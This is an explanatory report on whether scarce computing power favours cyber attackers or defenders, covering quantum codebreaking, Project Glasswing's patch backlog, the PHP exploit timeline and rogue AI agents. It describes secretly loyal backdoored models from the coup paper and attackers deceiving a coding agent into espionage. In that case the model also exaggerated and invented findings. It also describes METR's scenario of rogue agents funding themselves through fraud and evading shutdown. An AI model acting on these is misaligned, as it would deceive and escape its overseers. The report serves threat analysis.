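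For a 2,048-bit number, the sequence is far too long to write out. A quantum computer can process a combination of all the exponents at once. It then uses interference, which largely cancels out the wrong answers, to find how long the sequence runs before it repeats. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which has shorter keys than RSA and protects much of today's web traffic.

The work for Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key length. Doubling an RSA key would make the quantum attack about eight times as hard, but it would also make the defender's private-key calculations up to eight times as slow. Defenders therefore can't outpace the attack with little extra work by lengthening the key, as they could against the DES cracker. AES holds up better, because the best general quantum search needs about 2⁶⁴ steps for a 128-bit key and must do most of them one after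 another. A 256-bit key raises that to about 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly as many as a classical search needs for a 128-bit key.

No existing quantum computer is remotely large enough. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with Shor's algorithm is 21. But the estimated size of the machine for RSA-2048 keeps falling:

- In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million physical qubits and a running time of eight hours, as PostQuantum reports.
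- In 2025 Gidney reduced the number to less than one million.
- In 2026 a new design reduced it to 100,000, the result that Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, discusses.

Better methods alone produced that 200-fold reduction in seven years. The qubits counted here are physical ones, which make frequent errors, so a computer has to combine many of them into each reliable qubit. IBM's Starling, planned for 2029 with 200 reliable qubits, would be too small to attack RSA-2048, which takes more than a thousand.

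A quantum computer with fewer qubits can also take much longer to break a key. The most compact version of one 2026 design, which uses single atoms as qubits, would take 117 years to break one RSA-2048 key, though larger versions would be faster. A machine that breaks one key a month would threaten a few valuable targets, while one that breaks a key every few minutes would threaten ordinary traffic as well.

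### Recorded traffic and the ordinary computers that defend it

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until a suitable machine exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The copied traffic usually includes the public-key exchange in which the two computers agreed on their secret key. Whoever later breaks that exchange gets the key and can read the rest, however strong the AES encryption was.

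Suppose a ministry needs its files to stay secret for 20 years and finishes replacing its encryption in 2035. Files it sends just before then are safe only if no adversary has a large quantum computer before 2055. Signatures are less urgent, because someone who can forge a signature in 2040 cannot use it to log in to a system in 2026. US government deadlines reflect this difference. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures.

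The replacement, post-quantum encryption, runs on ordinary phones and servers. ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on keys, relies on equations with small errors in them. The public key consists of a grid of numbers A and the result of

b = A × s + e,

where s is secret and e is a list of small random errors. Without e, anyone could solve for s with school algebra. With it, and with hundreds of unknowns, nobody has found a practical method, even for a quantum computer. The owner only has to multiply and add small numbers, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. The public keys are larger, at around a kilobyte instead of 32 bytes for a common elliptic-curve key.

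So the attacker needs a kind of quantum computer that nobody has yet built and that would usually need refrigeration, while most defenders need a software update. Finding everything that has to change is the expensive part. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists steps such as taking an inventory of all uses of encryption and replacing equipment whose built-in signature checks cannot be updated.

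A better method of attack could also break the new encryption. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that attacks the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM. It beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, calls the resources it would need at real key sizes "galactic", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The panel recommends continuing the move to the new encryption, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that owners can replace a scheme quickly.

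Two days later, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had also found weaknesses in some encryption already in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* says that the agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate, widespread threat.

### What carries over to AI conflicts

In an AI conflict, as in codebreaking, a rare machine should matter when a task is too big for a few servers but not too big for the machine. A few servers are enough to break into a single network like AISI's Zero Energy, at $168, but attacking thousands of networks at once needs the rare machine. Codebreakers also gain from having many targets, since they can do part of the work once for all keys of the same length. iXBT reports that DeepMind's agents cut the average cost of each further 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30 compared with earlier techniques.

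The range of codebreaking problems that need a rare machine also changes over time. Between 1977 and 1998, the estimated price of a DES cracker fell by a factor of about 80. The HAWK attack moved a problem from the largest machines to a single server in 60 hours, and because Anthropic published the program, anyone can now run it.

Secrecy can slow the spread of a method. Britain hid the existence of Colossus until the 1970s, and the German army kept using the Lorenz cipher throughout the war. Today a company with an unreleased model may find a weakness months before anyone else and have to decide whom to tell. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers behind the RSA signature attack, argued in a discussion with Aaronson that cryptographers decided long ago to publish weaknesses openly after allowing time for repairs, often 90 days. Replacing the encryption in a power grid takes much longer than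 that.

Software has no equivalent of key length that a defender can easily increase to outpace an attacker's computing power. Extra computing power helps a hacker much as it helps a codebreaker. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 1.8 more steps with each doubling of the token budget, just as a brute-force attacker gains one more bit with each doubling of speed. But a defender cannot add 72 steps to an intrusion by changing a setting. Each additional barrier takes staff time and gets in the way of users, and the defender rarely knows how few steps the easiest route takes.

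The nearest equivalent is a mathematical proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Engineers have produced such proofs for a few small, critical programs, and AI may make them much easier to produce. But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

A thousand key-testing chips are exactly a thousand times as fast as one, and they search a recorded message without alerting anyone. Copies of an AI model differ because they can all overlook the same flaw, and their attempts on a live network can set off alarms.

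Software defenders have one advantage over the users of a broken cipher, because fixing a flaw shuts out anyone who finds it later. Someone who recorded RSA traffic in 2026 can wait as long as necessary to decrypt it, and no later upgrade will protect that traffic.

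## When does privileged access to computing power help defenders?

The main argument for keeping the strongest AI on a few machines in friendly hands is that defenders can find and fix software flaws before attackers find them. A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on chips it owns or rents, and everyone else has to send it requests. The company can refuse customers, monitor requests and cut off anyone who misuses the model. If its model is the best at finding flaws, it can let the makers of important software use it for some months before attackers have anything as good. A developer that publishes its weights loses these options once it releases them.

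Scarce computing power supports this plan in two ways. Few organisations can train such a model, which delays attackers. Searching much of the world's software also takes more inference than most defenders could afford on their own.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the companies and foundations that got access at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million of free use in total, or about $2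 million each if they shared it equally. At the later list price of $25 per million input tokens, $100 million would pay for 4 trillion input tokens.

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

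Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own search of open-source software had added 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that only 33 organisations supplied figures and that the project had led to more than 9,300 patches.

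Fixes have been much rarer in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic publishes a running count of its findings in this software. Coopersmith shared the May figures with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the security company VulnCheck analysed the November figures in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

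| Code searched | Count as of | Flaws found | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 partners' searches and Anthropic's verified open-source findings | October 2026 | about 134,500 | over 9,300 |
| Open-source software, including unchecked findings | May 2026 | 23,019 | 97 |
| Open-source software, including unchecked findings | November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 |

Even the first row has only about seven patches for every hundred flaws, although one patch can fix several. The open-source rows look worse partly because Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of the findings to maintainers by May. The count also misses some fixes, because VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as are on the company's list of fixes.

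The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims it would not document (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since attackers could use them while the flaws remain open, but outsiders can't check the claims until maintainers fix those flaws.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, and the count alone is not enough to decide between these explanations.

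### How large was the lead?

Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treats finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate skills. Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

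The gain in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The best counter-example is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

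Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in searching for flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves experts' time. If so, a large grant of computing power for ordinary models could have achieved much of what Glasswing did, without exclusive access.

Rivals were also close behind. By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch attributes the similar results to some comparisons using an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests that both models had nearly maxed out. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The defenders'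 head start was therefore probably between a few months and a year.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Whether a head start is long enough depends on everything that has to happen after the search. If defenders get a model H days before attackers do, a flaw is closed in time when

time to find + check + write the fix + install it < H + attacker's time to find and exploit.

More computing power helps both attackers and defenders search faster. It does less to speed up the other steps, where people have to read reports, agree on changes and restart machines.

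On average, a serious open-source flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch, which fits easily into a seven-month lead. The trouble is the queue. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75, and it had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. That left 1,282 to fix. Glasswing was then 45 days old, so at the same pace the rest would take

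1,282 ÷ (75 ÷ 45) ≈ 770 days,

or more than two years. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The pace of fixes seems to have fallen, although Anthropic expected it to rise because most of the usual 90 days for repairs still lay ahead. By the company's own incomplete count, fixes of all severities rose by only 120 between 22 May and 2 November. In the last eight weeks of that period, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

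Over the same eight weeks, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw, and that person could be an attacker.

Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source projects can, because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, customers of a scanning product that used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own programs. In October, Anthropic began sending unchecked findings to open-source projects that had agreed to receive them, so the maintainers have to check them instead. Curl's developers rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

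Once defenders release a fix, users need to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, then build an exploit that works against anyone who has not yet updated.

### The PHP emergency

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, show how quickly defenders can lose a head start. When PHP runs out of memory, it jumps to its clean-up code. If PHP was still building a data structure, the clean-up code treats it as complete, and an attacker who controls the unfinished bytes can take over the server. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years without seeing how dangerous it was, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

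Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* gives most of the dates:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Researchers at the companies Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI, find the flaws |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to exploit them |
| 20 October | A user of the forum Hacker News leaks some details |
| 21 October, about 02:00 GMT | Attackers try a working exploit on Amazon's decoys |
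| 21 October, 14:00 GMT | PHP releases the fixes |
| 45 minutes later | Cloudflare, which protects many websites, has seen tens of thousands of attempts |
| Within two hours | Hundreds of thousands of attempts, and later millions |

The researchers had a lead of at least seven weeks, but the maintainers used all of it to prepare the fixes. Attempts to exploit the flaws began before the fixes were released, so users had no time to install them first. The leak made little difference to the schedule. Infosecurity Magazine says that PHP had always planned to publish on 21 October, while Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* says the fixes came out a day early. The attempt on 17 October is more worrying because it suggests that somebody outside the group knew about the flaws before the leak. Nobody has explained how they knew, and Amazon could not tell whether the early attempts would have worked on real websites.

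Website owners then had to install the fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether the update had worked. Some, including French public bodies and the University of Vienna, took sites offline until they had patched them.

Most installations could not get an ordinary update, because 73% ran versions that PHP no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware. PHP published some source code for repairing versions 7.4 to 8.1, which owners had to build themselves or get from a supplier. It published nothing for earlier versions. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* puts the number of PHP servers visible on the internet at more than 5.1 million. If the 73% figure also applies to those servers, about 3.7 million ran unsupported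 versions.

Privileged access to patches did help. PHP gave them in advance to the organisations that distribute Linux, which could then have their own packages ready. But PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, who had argued for a long time over how to repair the problem without breaking other people's extensions, so a faster search for flaws would have given them more to do.

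### Can machines do the repairs?

If AI could also write and test the fixes, the queue might shrink. In DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, competing systems had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. By DARPA's count, the finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152.

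In July 2025, outside any contest, Google's agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database built into a huge number of phones and programs. Only attackers knew about the flaw at the time, and SQLite's developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled a real-world attempt to exploit a flaw.

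The contest's ratio of four patches for every five planted flaws is far higher than any in Glasswing's open-source count. But a contest can score a patch automatically, while the maintainer of a real program has to support it for years. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic's scanning product still requires a person to approve each patch. Automated repair probably helps most where one organisation writes the code, tests it and can update its users' machines itself.

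### Which defenders gain

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, compares the value of an operation minus its cost for a particular attacker and a particular defender. Slayton rejects general claims about which side has the advantage, including the common one that attackers have it in computer networks because they need only one way in. The costs depend mainly on how well each organisation manages complicated technology. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders, because causing precise physical damage takes a great deal of skill.

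On this view, the same AI model can help a bank's defenders and a small hospital's attackers, because the bank has engineers who can act on a thousand reports while the hospital may have nobody who can act on ten. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), B. Murphy and T. Stone examine organisations like the hospital. These "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Many have survived because attacking them was not worth the trouble.

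Cheap agents change that calculation. Suppose a break-in used to take a hired specialist a week and cost $5,000, and one in five led to a ransom payment. The attacker would need an average ransom of more than $25,000 to make a profit. If an agent does the same work for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's hardened network, the average ransom only has to exceed $840, which almost any clinic or school could pay. Murphy and Stone add that attackers will have exploits sooner after a flaw becomes known, so these organisations would need to patch faster than today's good defenders do.

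Giving the clinic's suppliers access to a frontier model might help the clinic, though giving the clinic access directly would not help much. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a patch or an alert. The customer never gives the model instructions, which makes it harder for a criminal posing as a customer to obtain an exploit. This arrangement works only while the model's weights stay on machines that the developer or its partners control. It protects the clinic if the supplier's updates install automatically, a feature most PHP servers lacked.

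### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview for vetted defenders, and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking. An Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the report on to US officials. Reddie, a Berkeley researcher who co-wrote *The LLM Mirage*, gives this account in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

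In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the Mythos or Fable models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

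US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreign users living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in one evening, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding. As far as the company could tell, the supposed bypass was asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The examples it saw were minor flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear rules and technical evidence.

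On 26 June the government let a list of trusted partners, including major American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June the government withdrew the export controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had nothing against extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

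The interruption lasted 19 days. It probably did little harm to defence, because other capable models remained available and most repairs were already waiting for people to act. It did not hinder attackers who used those other models.

### What allies learned

Ten days before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The order's ban covered the foreign organisations among them as well as Chinese intelligence agencies. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks and usually could not claim compensation. The French president warned that Europe could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

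It was also the first time a government had enforced export controls against the use of a running model, rather than shipments of chips or copies of weights. Foreign customers of American online software had not generally counted as receiving an export. Reddie thinks the law on this question is still unsettled.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. The possibility alone led Europe to spend billions on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, pool their computing power and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

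Woodward and Rogoyski also draw on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the hub of a network can watch the traffic as well as cut it off. A ministry outside the United States that wants an American model to check its software has to send that software, flaws included, to machines subject to American law. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which is a sensible precaution against criminals but gives foreign governments another reason to hesitate.

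### When the owner becomes the attacker

Whoever controls the machines also decides who counts as a defender, and nothing technical prevents them from choosing friends over critics. For example, Anthropic has offered vetted users three levels of access since October 2026. Anthropic and the US government together choose who gets the least restricted level. Those users may test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers if they have authorisation.

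A list of unrepaired flaws can also be used to attack. The NSA kept a Microsoft Windows flaw secret for years so that it could exploit it. In 2017 the exploit leaked, and others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. AI developers now hold much longer lists. An unreleased Anthropic model built working exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, according to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*. Anthropic told the software makers before it published the results, but a company with other intentions, or one under secret government orders, could have kept the flaws to itself.

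Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this worry much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that seizing a country has always required many helpers. A general needs soldiers who will shoot, and a president who ignores an election needs officials who will carry out illegal orders. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that is more capable than people could remove this protection, even in an established democracy.

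Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The model would pass its security tests, be deployed in the armed forces and later turn against them on that person's behalf. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could build the same loyalty into them.

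Scarce machines matter most directly to the argument when only a few insiders have access to a powerful model. They could use it for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design before anyone outside knew it existed. If each copy needs 32 H100s, a site with the computing power of Colossus 2 could run about 35,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, each doing several tasks at once. If those copies worked as well as the best human specialists, a few executives or officials would have the equivalent of a large intelligence agency, without employees who could resign or talk to a journalist.

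Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies forbid their models from helping with a coup, enforce that ban on their own senior staff, and audit models for secret loyalties. They also recommend that companies share their strongest systems with several parties, so that no small group has sole access. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

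The rules Davidson and colleagues propose would be much easier to agree on before anyone knows who would benefit from breaking them, even if the danger is remote. Today's agents can break into a company's network, but a coup also needs people to occupy buildings and guard prisoners. Davidson and colleagues are writing about more advanced systems, however, and the need for human soldiers protects a country less as its army automates.

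Competition between AI companies is a better safeguard against a takeover. GPT-5.5 appeared soon after Mythos Preview, and a lead of a few months leaves little time to take over a country. But this protection weakens if one company pulls ahead, and it does little against a government that can give orders to all the leading companies. In June, the Commerce Department stopped a company within hours. A government could use that power to restrain a dangerous company, but it could also abuse it.

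Sharing a model's weights also increases the risk of theft, because every additional organisation that holds them is another place from which someone could steal them. The owner can reduce this risk by letting others use the model without giving them the weights, as in Glasswing, but then it can still withdraw everyone's access. Audits have a similar weakness, because the people with the most to hide may control what the auditors see.

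Buying from several suppliers is the easiest of these checks to start now, and it also guards against ordinary interruptions. A European ministry that used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would still have had access to one of them on 13 June, though it would have lost both if Lutnick had sent the same letter to both companies.

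## Can criminals or rogue AI agents get enough computing power to matter?

An attacker without a supercomputer can rent AI chips, open an ordinary account with an AI company, take over someone else's cloud account, or run a stolen model. Any of these can supply enough computing power to break into a hospital or a mid-sized company. But they supply far less than the largest developers have, and the chips usually belong to someone who can cut the attacker off.

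### Renting chips

Organised criminals can afford to rent AI chips. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, $1 million a month rents about 685 H100s around the clock, enough to run 21 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips each. Because the criminals would run the model themselves, no AI developer would see their requests or be able to cut them off. The cloud company could cut them off, but it normally sees only who is paying and how busy the chips are, not what the model is writing.

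Bigger orders attract more attention. A company that rents out chips may know little about a customer who takes 32 for a weekend, but before committing 10,000 for a year it will want a contract and proof that the customer can pay the $175 million bill. It may not have 10,000 available, since AI developers reserve large blocks in advance.

### Espionage through ordinary accounts

In 2025, a Chinese state-linked group used ordinary accounts to run Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

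At its busiest, the operation sent several requests a second, faster than any person could type. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 intrusions at once.

The hackers also had to check everything the model reported, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the obstacle is probably smaller now.

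The hackers had lied to the model about the purpose of the work, and each request looked harmless by itself, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. An attacker who relies on a developer's machines therefore runs a greater risk of detection with every additional hour of computing, while one who runs an open-weight model on rented chips has no developer watching.

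### Stolen logins and stolen models

Criminals who steal a cloud login can run AI models at the victim's expense. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves doing this and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. That would rent about 960 H100 chips for a day, but the thieves would be using fewer, because the price of a model's output also covers the developer's profit and other costs.

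A stolen cloud account can provide enough computing power for a serious attack, but access is unreliable. Cloud companies limit how much an account may use, and a customer who normally spends $500 a day will probably notice a bill for $46,000. Thieves can replace a closed account with another stolen one, but it would be hard to keep a large group of agents running for months this way.

Stealing a model's weights has more lasting consequences. The thief avoids the cost of training, about $139 million in the earlier example of 10²⁶ operations, and can remove the model's safeguards. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy or withdraw access to it.

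But the thief still needs chips to run the model. A thousand copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need 32,000 H100s and cost $1.5 million a day. Few criminal groups could pay that for long, but a state could run the copies on machines it already owns. Huawei's site at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could run about 2,500 copies.

The value of a stolen model also falls as free ones improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, six to seven months behind the closed models in hacking ability. A thief who steals a newly released closed model therefore has it about half a year before an equivalent can be downloaded for free, though stealing an unreleased model would give a longer lead.

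### METR's estimate for rogue agents

A rogue AI agent would have to get computing power much as a criminal does, but without a person to sign contracts or supervise the work. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, gave the first detailed estimate of how much such agents could get. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published it in November 2024. The paper is about agents whose weights are already outside their developer's control. The agents would earn money, spend it on chips to run more copies of themselves, and avoid being shut down.

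Clymer and colleagues considered whether rogue AI agents could earn money through business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a co-worker or supplier to obtain a payment. Agents that captured 5% of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The researchers thought that agents could probably get past basic identity checks and hide many small clusters from the authorities. They found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents, and treated roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents as the scale at which it would become seriously dangerous. They disagreed among themselves about how important the threat was.

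Renting 10,000 H100s for a year costs $175 million at $2 per chip per hour. Agents that earned hundreds of millions of dollars could pay for that if the fraud worked as assumed and they kept most of the money.

The supply of chips has grown enormously since the estimate. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, cites a figure of about 4 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024, of which 10,000 would be 0.25%. A year later about 16 million H100-equivalents of all makes were running, according to Epoch AI, and 10,000 of those was only

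10,000 ÷ 16,000,000 ≈ 0.06%.

In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 10,000 about every 11 hours. Among so many chips, a group of 10,000 is easier to overlook, but it also gives its owner less power relative to everyone else.

A fixed number of chips is a poor long-term measure of danger because better models have made each chip more dangerous, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed. The cost of AI performance has also fallen. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of reaching a given level on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If hacking followed the same trend, work that cost as much as renting 10,000 H100s one year would cost as much as renting about 770 the next, assuming the rental price per chip stayed the same.

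### How many agents could 10,000 chips run?

Suppose that the agents use Kimi K3 and that all the chips are H100s. At 32 chips a copy, 10,000 chips hold 312 copies. Each group of 32 has 2,560 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 1,560, which leaves 1,000 for the text the agents are working on. If each agent needs 50 gigabytes, one copy can serve 20 agents at once:

312 × 20 ≈ 6,200 agents.

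The 50 gigabytes is an assumption, and halving it would double the result as long as the chips could keep up. The agents' speed is also uncertain. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that an AI worker produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 a second. Twenty agents working at that speed would use about 3% of the arithmetic the chips can deliver, but they would probably run slower because the chips could not read the weights from memory fast enough.

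Other estimates provide a rough check. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, and 0.06% of that is about 4,200. Milkweed calculates that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 10,000 chips would do the work of 20,000 experts working at once.

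Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. If that total grows 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 135 million by the end of 2027, or 0.24 to 1.3 agents per H100-equivalent.

| Basis of the estimate | Agents on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 20 agents per copy | 6,200 |
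| Proportional share of the world's AI workers | 4,200 |
| Epoch AI's range for frontier models | 2,400–13,000 |
| Milkweed's rate for expert work | 20,000 |

Computing power equal to 10,000 H100s could probably run several thousand agents based on a strong model. It could run many more agents based on smaller models, but each would be less capable. Epoch AI's worldwide estimate rises to billions of agents with efficient open models.

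A human gang could not make full use of so many agents if it had to supervise them as the hackers of 2025 did. At 25 agents per person, 6,200 agents would need about 250 operators. The gang with $1 million a month could run 420 agents and would need 17 operators. Criminals may therefore run out of skilled, trustworthy people before they run out of chips. Rogue agents would not need human operators, but they would also have nobody to correct their mistakes.

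Cheap AI agents have not yet caused an obvious increase in cybercrime against the public. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share affected. But a poll of individuals would miss many attacks on companies, and three months is a short time for criminals to change how they work.

### Could a rogue population keep growing?

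The argument for continued growth is that an agent can pay for its own chips and save towards another copy if its average earnings, after losses to police and banks, exceed its running costs. A group of 32 H100s costs $64 an hour and runs 20 agents, so each agent must earn more than $3.20 an hour. A single $100,000 fraud would keep one agent running for more than three and a half years. This calculation sets no upper limit on the number of agents.

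The amount of money that criminals can steal does limit how much computing power they can get. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $814 million in ransomware payments in 2024. That would rent about 46,000 H100s for a year, or 0.3% of the world's chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic alone was spending about 50 times as much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's computing bill is growing about fourfold a year. Rogue agents that wanted a larger share would have to find legal work, or steal on a scale that would make governments search much harder for them.

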